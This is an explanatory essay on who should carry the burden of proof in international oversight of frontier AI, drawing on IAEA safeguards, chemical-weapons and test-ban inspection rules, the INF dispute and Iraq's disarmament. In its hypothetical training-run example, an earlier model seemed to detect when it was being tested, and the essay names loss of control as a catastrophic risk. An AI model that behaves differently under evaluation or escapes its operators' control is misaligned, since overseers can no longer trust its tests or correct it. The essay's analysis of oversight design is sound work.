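# Burden of proof in international AI oversight: must developers prove safety or inspectors prove violations?

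## What a burden of proof decides

International oversight of frontier AI means states checking, under some agreement, that the most capable AI systems do not endanger people outside the company or country that builds them. Researchers have proposed a number of such agreements since 2023, drawing on two older traditions. Arms control generally uses violation-based oversight, in which a state may continue an activity unless inspectors establish that it broke an agreed rule. In nuclear licensing and aviation, an applicant must show a regulator that a reactor or new type of aircraft is acceptably safe before starting the reactor or flying passengers. Applied to AI, this second rule is called affirmative safety, as in Wasil, Clymer and colleagues' *Affirmative safety* (2024). The two traditions place the burden of proof on different sides. The side that bears it must supply convincing evidence,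 and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, defines it by what models can do and sets no size threshold. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, looks at the models that took the most compute to train. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would start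 regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but more of it tends to bring more capability, and it is especially useful to regulators because it can be measured.

One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The World Internet Conference counts it among the catastrophic risks and acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger such risks remain poorly understood. Anyone who rules on a new model may therefore have to rely on inconclusive evidence.

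### Three questions in one phrase

Courts have used "burden of proof" to mean both a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade, and the two can fall on different people. Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, an article on American criminal trials, declined to use the phrase because of this ambiguity. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, give the example of a man on trial for murder who says he acted in self-defence. He must put forward some evidence of it, or the court will not consider the point. Once he does, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence, or he goes free.

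An AI agreement could split the duties in the same way. It could require a developer to hand over training logs and test results, which inspectors could hardly get elsewhere, and still leave inspectors with the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade an international panel that something was wrong. Underwood points out that either party may introduce the evidence that meets the burden, so if the developer carried it instead, a government's own test of a model could be enough.

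The standard of proof, which is a separate matter, sets how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Underwood suggests thinking of the standard as defining a zone where the dispute is too close to decide. In most civil cases the zone is tiny, because only an exact tie falls into it. In criminal cases it is wide and includes many cases where the evidence leans towards guilt.

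Suppose, for illustration, that a panel must judge whether an AI model's risk is below an agreed level, and that the side with the burden of proof must bring the panel to 90% confidence. If the developer has the burden, the panel allows the model only if it is at least 90% confident that the risk is below the level. If inspectors have the burden, the panel stops the model only if it is at least 90% confident that the risk is above the level. A panel that is 60% confident that the risk is below the level would therefore stop the model in the first case and allow it in the second. The burden decides the outcome in the same way whenever the panel's confidence is between 10% and 90%. If the standard were only "more likely than not", 60% confidence would be enough to allow the model in both cases. Who has the burden therefore matters only if the standard is demanding or the evidence is very evenly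 balanced.

The burden of proof sets the default outcome. According to Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, it settles who loses when there is no evidence or the answer is "simply too difficult to find". In a criminal case, a prosecutor who fails to meet the burden loses for good, because an acquittal bars a second prosecution. Industry oversight is usually less final. The activity continues or stays forbidden, and either side can return later with better evidence.

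### A training run that nobody can judge

Imagine an AI laboratory that plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. An international agreement forbids training runs whose risk of loss of control is above a set level, called the risk threshold. This example uses a threshold of 1 in 100,000, which Wasil and colleagues offer as an illustration. They do not say what period the figure covers, which a real agreement would have to specify. The laboratory has declared its plans and followed every other rule.

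The evidence is inconclusive. The previous model behaved well in nearly all its tests, but in a few it seemed to detect that it was being tested. Some specialists put the risk from the new model at one in a million and others at one in a hundred, and nobody has an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

Under violation-based oversight, the run proceeds because inspectors would have to establish that the laboratory is breaking the agreement, and a disputed forecast does not establish that. Under affirmative safety, the laboratory would have to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. It cannot, so the run does not proceed. For Wasil and colleagues, a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. Belfield likewise argues that a training run should not happen if regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough.

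The model, the laboratory, the specialists and the state of knowledge are the same in both versions, so neither result should be read as a finding about the model. Prakken and Sartor point out that a judge need not believe a claim is false just because a party failed to prove it. If a run proceeds because inspectors could not make their case, it has not passed a safety test, nor does having to wait show that a laboratory has built something dangerous.

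Clauses that seem merely procedural can also set the default outcome. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps training compute and asks when its members should raise the cap. One option is to raise it once safety research has lowered the risk enough, though Finke calls determining this an open problem. The cap then stays in place while there is doubt. Another option is to set a fixed expiry date and hold a conference where members vote on an extension. If they cannot agree to extend the cap, it lapses, so doubt favours developers.

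### Broken rules and safe systems

In the laboratory example, both sides argued over the same proposition about the risk from a particular model. In practice, the two forms of oversight usually concern different propositions.

The claim that someone broke a rule is about conduct, such as training a model above the compute limit or failing to declare a data centre. That conduct may have left traces in purchase records, electricity use or the chips themselves. Finding and weighing such traces is called verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. The handbook stresses clear definitions, and compute suits this kind of oversight because a limit can be defined as a number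 that inspectors can check, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.

To claim that an AI system is acceptably safe is to make a claim about its future behaviour, including with new users and in untested situations. Even honest and complete records cannot prove this directly. Developers usually support such a claim with a safety case, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as a structured argument, made before they build and deploy AI systems, that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The evidence may include facts about the past, such as test results and training methods, but the argument must show what those facts imply about how the system will behave.

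Who carries the burden and what they must prove can vary independently, which gives four possible rules.

| Who carries the burden | Claim about conduct | Claim about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors or regulators | They must show that a party broke a rule | They must show that the system is too dangerous |
| Developer or its state | It must show that it kept the rules | It must show that the system is acceptably safe |

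Inspectors must prove something about conduct under violation-based oversight, while developers must prove something about risk under affirmative safety. These burdens can also be swapped. A state under suspicion may have to show that it has complied, and policymakers may have to prove that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Righetti, a researcher who assumes that policymakers will face this second burden and wants tests strong enough to meet it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a biological weapon. They contrast this with the view of Miotti and Wasil, who would require developers to give affirmative evidence of safety.

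Moving from violation-based oversight to affirmative safety therefore changes both who must produce the evidence and what must be proved, and an argument for one change may not support the other. For example, developers know the most about their own models, which is a reason to make them produce the evidence, but this doesn't show that anyone can prove a claim about a model's future behaviour. The choice of what must be proved also matters because a developer can follow every rule in a treaty and still train something dangerous that the drafters did not foresee, or break a rule by declaring a harmless model two weeks late.

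### False alarm and missed danger

Any oversight rule can stop something harmless (a false alarm) or let something harmful go ahead (a missed danger). The default outcome determines which error is more common.

Suppose the evidence is inconclusive for a hundred planned training runs, five of which would end badly. If the default is permission, all hundred go ahead, with five missed dangers and no false alarms. Refusing them all by default avoids the five dangers but produces 95 false alarms. A regulator could soften the refusal by asking developers for less proof. If the lower standard lets sixty runs through, two of them dangerous, false alarms fall from 95 to 37 and missed dangers rise from none to two. To reduce both kinds of error together, the regulator needs better evidence, so that fewer runs are in doubt to begin with.

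Verification can produce both false alarms and missed violations even when the rule is simple. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that monitoring technology can raise false alarms about non-compliance unless people screen the data carefully. They also hold that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary. Their test for an arms-control treaty is whether inspectors have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act, so a treaty can pass even if inspectors miss small violations. Whether AI oversight can also tolerate misses depends on how much harm a single missed violation could do and whether anyone could still respond afterwards.

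The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm harms the developer and everyone who would have used the model, while a missed danger may harm people in countries that had no say in the training run.

### Developers, states and an international body

Treaties bind states, but companies build most frontier models. Under a treaty, a duty on developers therefore becomes a duty on their state. Space law has worked this way since 1967. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for what private entities do in space and requires the appropriate state to give those entities "authorization and continuing supervision" (United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*). A private launch company answers to its own government, which answers to other governments.

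For AI, this means there may be two burdens at two levels, and they need not match. In Belfield's scheme, a company might have to submit a structured case to its own government that a training run is acceptably safe, while an International AI Agency monitors the national regimes. The agency would mainly judge the state's conduct, specifically whether it runs a proper system of oversight. The scheme could thus combine affirmative safety for companies with something close to violation-based oversight for states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more direct arrangement, in which an international body itself approves or rejects the developer's safety case and so has to judge a claim about the model's future behaviour.

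Much depends on national regulators, because an international body that relies on them can be no better informed than they are. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. The state is also in an awkward position, because it judges its own companies and then has to defend that judgement to rival states. If the model comes from a government laboratory, the state is also the developer.

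### How real regimes mix the rules

Few working regimes place the burden of proof on the same side throughout. Under its safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons, but it starts from accounts that the state itself must supply. Inspectors still check reactors and aircraft for breaches after they are licensed.

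Voting rules can also shift the default. Some arms-control treaties let a member demand a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of cheating. UNIDIR and VERTIC distinguish a "red light" system, where the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, from a "green light" system, where it needs the body's approval. If the body is deadlocked, the inspection goes ahead only under the red-light system. Other members may also treat a refusal to receive inspectors as an admission of non-compliance, in which case the inspectors may never have to prove the original suspicion.

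Tagging does something similar with physical objects. Where a treaty allows a limited number of missiles, each permitted missile can carry a unique tag, and any missile without one is automatically a violation. Inspectors can then show that a state has exceeded its limit by finding one untagged missile, without counting the whole arsenal. The state is responsible for tagging every missile it means to keep.

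An AI regime could shift the burden of proof partway through a project. Before a training run, the developer has to persuade an international body that the system will be safe. Once the body approves this safety case, the developer's plans for training, testing and deployment become commitments. After the run starts, inspectors have to show that the developer departed from those plans, unless the agreement provides otherwise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could re-run parts of the computation to check that the training matched what the developer had declared.

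## How arms-control inspectors establish a violation

The IAEA runs the most elaborate system of violation-based oversight under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The detailed terms follow the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, usually cited as INFCIRC/153. A case under this model begins with a state's own accounts and can end at the UN Security Council, and the burden of proof can shift along the way.

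For example, a country without nuclear weapons might have a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium.

### The state's accounts

The country has to speak first. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, it sends the IAEA a report on all its nuclear material. It divides its facilities into "material balance areas", each with its own accounts, and reports every later change in an area's stock, usually within a month or so. From time to time the plant's operator also measures everything on hand. The gap between what the books imply and what the operator measures is the "material unaccounted for":

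material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose the plant opened the year with 162 kg of plutonium, added 800 kg and shipped out 790 kg. According to its records, it should have 172 kg left, but the operator measures only 160 kg, so 12 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 12 kg matters depends on what someone could do with it. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20% of the uranium. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

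The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These two sets of figures help specify the objective of IAEA safeguards in paragraph 28 of the model agreement, which is the "timely detection" of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. A compute limit in an AI agreement would work similarly, although the link between 8 kg of plutonium and a bomb is much firmer than that between any number of FLOP and a catastrophe.

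So far the state has supplied nearly all the evidence, but it has not had to persuade anyone that it is innocent.

### Checking the cans

Inspectors next visit the plant. The IAEA must normally give a plutonium plant at least 24 hours' notice, though it may make some routine visits unannounced. Suppose the 160 kg is stored in 100 cans and the operator has declared 1.6 kg in each. Measuring every can precisely would be slow, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective. So the inspectors check a random sample.

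To get 8 kg out of the store, the state could empty five cans and refill them with something else. The sample needs to be large enough that it will probably include at least one of the five. The IAEA glossary gives this formula, rounded up to a whole number:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, d is the number the state would have to falsify, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing all the falsified items. If inspectors check n of the N items, each item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of going unchecked, and the probability that all d falsified items go unchecked is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

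If 5 of 100 cans are false (N = 100, d = 5) and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all five (β = 0.1), the sample size is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)), or about 36.9. Inspectors therefore check 37 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one false can. The IAEA calls 90% a high verification level. Its medium level, 50%, requires 13 cans, and its low level, 20%, requires five.

The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a falsified can when they pick one. A state could make that harder by taking 80 g from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. Each can would then be only 5% short, and an instrument that merely confirms the presence of plutonium would not detect the shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, some for finding cans with most of their contents missing and others precise enough to find small shortfalls.

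Suppose all 37 cans turn out to be sound. If five cans had been false, an inspection like this one would have found at least one of them nine times in ten. This does not make it 90% likely that the state is honest, because that probability also depends on how likely cheating seemed before the inspection. An inspector who started with a 50% suspicion that five cans were false should now put it at about 9%, and one who started at 10% should now put it at about 1%. The sample is much weaker evidence against a smaller theft, since it would catch a single falsified can only 37% of the time.

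Inspecting declared facilities provides no evidence about plutonium that a state never declared and keeps in another building. The IAEA concentrated on declared facilities until the 1990s, when the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led it to look at each country as a whole. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a state has this protocol in force and the IAEA's evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

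In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article on international organisations in arms control, Ifft argues that an inspectorate may know enough to find a state in non-compliance but should be careful about certifying compliance, because inspectors may have gone to the wrong site or arrived at the wrong time. He also warns against taking this caution too far, since disputes would never end if inspectors had to rule out every possibility. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that a cheating state may, in rare cases, use inspections to support a false claim of compliance.

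Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that a state can never be sure its violation will go unnoticed, even if the inspection system is not fully effective. A government that would lose a great deal from exposure may be unwilling to take a 50% chance of it. This argument is much weaker for a government that does not mind being caught.

### When the books do not balance

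Inspectors sample the cans to catch a state that falsifies its records. A state that steals plutonium could instead leave the shortfall in its books and blame it on inaccurate instruments. In the example, the operator's own figures show 12 kg missing, which is one and a half significant quantities.

In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid and powder, some imbalance is normal. The IAEA glossary lists an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, given as a standard deviation (the typical size of random error). If this applies to the 800 kg that passes through the plant, the standard deviation is 8 kg. IAEA analysts start by assuming that nothing is missing and reject that assumption only if the imbalance is too large for measurement error to explain, typically more than two or three standard deviations. With a limit of two, the imbalance would have to exceed 16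 kg, so a shortfall of 12 kg would not count as statistically significant, even though it could be enough for a bomb.

The test would also miss most thefts of a single significant quantity. If the state had taken 8 kg, the measured imbalance would exceed 16 kg only about 16% of the time. Lowering the limit to 8 kg would raise the detection rate to 50%, but an honest plant would fall outside the limits in about one accounting period in three. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate low, at 1% for example, and accepts that this test will miss more thefts. It can also use other evidence, such as seals, cameras and the running total of imbalances over several periods, in which repeated small thefts would add up.

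At this stage the inspectors bear the burden of proof, and they meet it only if the numbers are very hard to explain without a violation.

Now suppose the shortfall is 20 kg. The IAEA treats a significant difference like this as a possible "anomaly", an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. The state must explain the difference when the IAEA asks. If the explanation is inadequate, the IAEA may seek a special inspection, with access to places that routine inspectors cannot enter. It must first consult the state and agree with it on the extra access. If they disagree, the matter can go to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency. Under paragraph 18 of the model agreement, the Board can call on the state to take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even during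 a formal dispute.

North Korea went through most of these steps in 1992 and 1993. It declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, although inspectors had not found a bomb or shown where any missing plutonium had gone.

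### What the Board has to find

The IAEA's Board, not its inspectors, formally decides whether a state has failed to comply. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

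The Board can make the same report without finding that diversion took place. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, it need only find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to the negotiators' worry that the agency would seldom be able to prove diversion. They wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could. Carlson relies heavily on a history of the talks that American participants prepared for the US arms control agency. Experts from other countries reviewed that history, but the official records are not available for comparison.

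Paragraph 28 also makes the inspectors' task easier by covering diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". According to the IAEA, this means the agency does not have to determine what a state did with missing material. Carlson considers this essential because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a weapon. However, he does not think that inspectors' not knowing what happened to the material is enough by itself to establish diversion. He would apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, which requires the Board to have enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not.

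Read literally, paragraph 19 goes further and allows the Board to act against a state when the evidence is inconclusive. That would put the burden of proof on the state, even though its duty not to divert material is an ordinary arms-control rule. The paragraph does give the state some protection, because the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Carlson takes the word "may" in the paragraph to confirm the Board's power to find non-compliance on strong suspicion, but denies that it lets the Board stay silent after such a finding. In either case, the Board must first decide that the doubts are serious enough, and the text sets no threshold for this.

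In Carlson's account, the burden shifts to the state after something has gone wrong. If a state failed to declare nuclear material, the agency starts by presuming that the failure may have been part of a plan to divert the material, and the state has to convince the agency otherwise. This reverses the roles in Prakken and Sartor's self-defence example, because the inspectors must find something suspicious before the state has to explain it.

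A state can meet this burden. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson points to poor training, a lack of regulatory independence and other weaknesses in both countries, which made an innocent explanation more plausible. He thinks an undeclared enrichment plant would be much harder to explain away, and that the Board would probably conclude diversion was the most likely reason.

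Refusing to cooperate is treated more strictly. If a state blocks inspections, the agency may never learn whether the state diverted anything, and Carlson argues that the Board can then find non-compliance without deciding that question. If inspectors always had to prove the underlying violation, a guilty state could protect itself by keeping the evidence from them.

The disadvantage is that states cannot easily predict the verdict, because the standard of proof is in practice whatever persuades a majority of the governments voting on the Board. By 2022 Carlson counted six states that the Board had found in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), but he found no accepted definition of "diversion" or "non-compliance". *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* criticises inconsistencies in how the agency reported the cases of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, and Iran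 tried to exploit those inconsistencies. A state that thinks the Board has been unfair also has little recourse, because the model agreement excludes findings under paragraph 19 from arbitration.

Even a finding of non-compliance does not guarantee a penalty. In 2003 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again, citing both its non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that it had not diverted material. When Ifft wrote about the case, neither the Council nor the General Assembly had taken any action. The Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member, so its default outcome is to do nothing. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this default for the return of UN sanctions.)

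### Who wins a tied vote

Under the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties, governments can vote much earlier, on whether inspectors may visit a suspected state at all.

Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of any site in a member state. Once a member requests one, the Convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. Three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, must vote against the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe this as a "red light" system.

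The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a "green light" system, in which an on-site inspection needs approval before it can begin. When a member suspects a secret nuclear test and requests an inspection, the Executive Council has 96 hours to decide. Under Article IV, at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 governments that want to avoid a dispute can block the inspection by abstaining. Once the inspection has begun, the default is reversed. Inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, votes to end it.

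| Decision | Votes required | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a chemical challenge inspection | 31 of 41 against it | The inspection goes ahead |
| Find a breach of the chemical convention | 28 of 41 in favour | No finding |
| Start a test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | No inspection |
| End a test-ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 in favour of ending it | The inspection continues |
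| Find non-compliance with IAEA safeguards | A majority of Board members present and voting | No finding |

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easy to start an investigation and harder to reach a verdict. A finding of non-compliance would be a matter of substance, which requires the votes of at least 28 members of the Executive Council, a two-thirds majority. This seems sensible, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a false accusation by an international body. Inspectors may still see military or commercial secrets, so the Convention allows the inspected state to protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Council can also consider making a state that abuses its right to request an inspection pay some of the costs.

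Article IX also requires the inspected state to "make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". This duty is much weaker than affirmative safety. The state has to let inspectors in, answer their questions and, where it withholds full access, try to settle the concern in some other way. If it does all of this and the inspectors are still unsure, it has met its obligation, and those who allege a breach still have to persuade 28 members. The test-ban treaty contains a similar duty.

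Neither procedure has been used much. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, written in about 2004, reports more than 1,300 inspections under the chemical convention by then, but no member had requested a challenge inspection. A red-light rule has little effect if no government is willing to make an accusation. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used its voting rule to approve an inspection.

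The test-ban treaty also shows that what inspectors must prove depends on how a violation is defined. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions, but not preparations for them. Ifft notes that even clear evidence of apparent preparations would not be a valid reason to request an inspection, because the United States wanted states to be able to prepare for a test in case they needed to withdraw. An inspector who found a shaft, cables and measuring equipment, but no sign of an explosion, would not have found a violation.

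### When each side judges the other

Treaties between two rivals usually have no board or executive council. Ifft explains that under the main agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side judged the other's compliance and raised its concerns in a joint commission that met in secret. Inspection teams could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This made their visits less confrontational, and it left the judgement to governments, which might need intelligence that the inspectors did not have to establish a violation.

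The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties carried out 851 inspections over 13 years. At a missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors X-rayed canisters to check that they did not contain banned missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two countries eliminated the last of the missiles, and the association considered this probably more verification than the treaty needed. The dispute that ended the treaty became public only after these inspections had stopped.

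In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied having such a missile. After the United States named it publicly, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 km. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, set out the American case in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

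The United States said it had given Russia details of the tests, including their coordinates, but it published little of the underlying intelligence. Ifft describes this as a general difficulty, because intelligence services are reluctant to reveal how they get their information. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military officers to see the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow. The United States stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not prove the missile's range.

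Each government demanded proof and rejected what the other offered. Russia wanted the evidence behind the accusation. The United States no longer accepted Russian explanations as enough and wanted Russia to verifiably destroy the missiles and their launchers. The treaty provided no neutral body to decide which side had the burden of proof or whether anyone had met it. The accusation is credible because Coats's account was detailed and America's allies accepted it, but a country outside the dispute had few ways to check it.

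In such a system an accusing state needs to convince only itself before it acts, which can produce false alarms. Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who were too ready to mistake earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. An accused state can also deny a violation for years without any court or council ruling against it. Russia kept the 9M729 throughout the dispute and accused the United States of placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

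In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In October 2020 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia inspect the American launchers in Europe for cruise missiles and that NATO inspect Kaliningrad for Russia's 9M729 missile, but the two sides never agreed on such inspections.

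## Iraq and Iran: when the inspected state had to prove compliance

States have rarely put the burden of proof on another state as openly as they did with Iraq and Iran. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council required it to disclose its banned weapons and satisfy inspectors that they were gone. This settled in advance who had to prove its case, which no rule did when the United States accused Russia over the 9M729 missile. Iran has faced a narrower version of the demand on Iraq since inspectors found traces of uranium that it could not explain.

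### Iraq's duty to disclose

Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear weapons programme, its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, along with the related factories and laboratories. It had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest and supervised its destruction. UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied.

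Iraq's declarations were false from the beginning. In March 1992 it admitted that it had hidden 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions, but said that it had since destroyed them in secret. UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, gives these figures in its history, the *Compendium of Iraq’s Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, Iraq had held back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq broke resolution 687 by destroying them without international supervision, and no inspector witnessed the destruction.

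In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, describes a pattern of "cheat and retreat" in which Iraq admitted part of an undeclared activity once inspectors had firm evidence of it, then presented the admission as complete. In 1991, for example, Iraq declared only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005).

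In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents from his chicken farm. The documents showed that Iraq had misled inspectors for four years. UNSCOM (1999) told the Security Council that it had needed to revise its earlier favourable conclusions because it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value. After 1995 it asked for documents or physical remains as evidence.

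In August 1998, Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof by demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. It argued that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose and the inspectors only the duty to check, and that swapping these duties would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information.

### Gaps in the accounts

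By then UNSCOM had destroyed most of what it knew about. What remained was a list of items for which Iraq had an explanation and too little evidence. These examples come from UNSCOM's report to the Council:

| Item | Iraq's account | Why inspectors could not confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent | Lost shortly after the 1991 war | They found no trace of the shells |
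| About 500 R-400 aerial bombs | Destroyed in secret | The remains were too badly damaged to count |
| VX | 3.9 tonnes made, none put into weapons | Iraq had no verifiable evidence for its 1990 production, and laboratories found traces of VX on warhead fragments |
| Seven Iraqi-made missiles | Destroyed in secret | They found no remains |
| More than 500 tonnes of missile propellant | Destroyed in secret | Iraq did not supply an inventory |

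Iraq argued that the missing shells no longer mattered because the mustard agent would have decayed long ago. But inspectors had recovered a dozen other shells in 1997 and 1998, and the agent inside was still 94 to 97% pure.

Like the "material unaccounted for" at a plutonium plant, Iraq's missing shells and missiles were differences between two sets of figures. Nobody had seen the weapons themselves. In many cases UNSCOM had started from Iraq's declared total, which it could not verify, so the true gap could have been larger, or there might have been none.

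UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it. A year later the Security Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. The new resolution required less of Iraq, which could have sanctions suspended in return for cooperation and progress on disarmament, as the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) explains. UNMOVIC still did not have to prove that Iraq had weapons. It would keep reviewing the evidence until it could say with "reasonable certainty" that there were none, although some doubt would always remain. Iraq kept the inspectors out for another three years.

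### Weapons or better accounts

Under threat of an American invasion, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes.

Blix briefed the Council on 25 November, as the first inspectors reached Baghdad. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof* reported that his teams would assume Iraq had weapons of mass destruction unless it could prove otherwise. Blix himself put it more mildly, saying that if the Iraqis wanted to be believed, "they had better provide either the weapons, if they remain ...". He thought it reasonable to expect records, since a government that makes mustard gas would normally keep track of it.

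The newspaper also listed what the earlier inspectors had left unaccounted for: 360 tons of chemical agents, 30,000 munitions, 7,000 litres of anthrax, some VX and 3,000 tons of precursors for biological weapons. The last item should probably read "chemical weapons", since precursors are ingredients of those. The anthrax figure was an estimate of how much Iraq could have made beyond what it had declared, but a reader could easily have mistaken the list for an inventory of what Iraq had.

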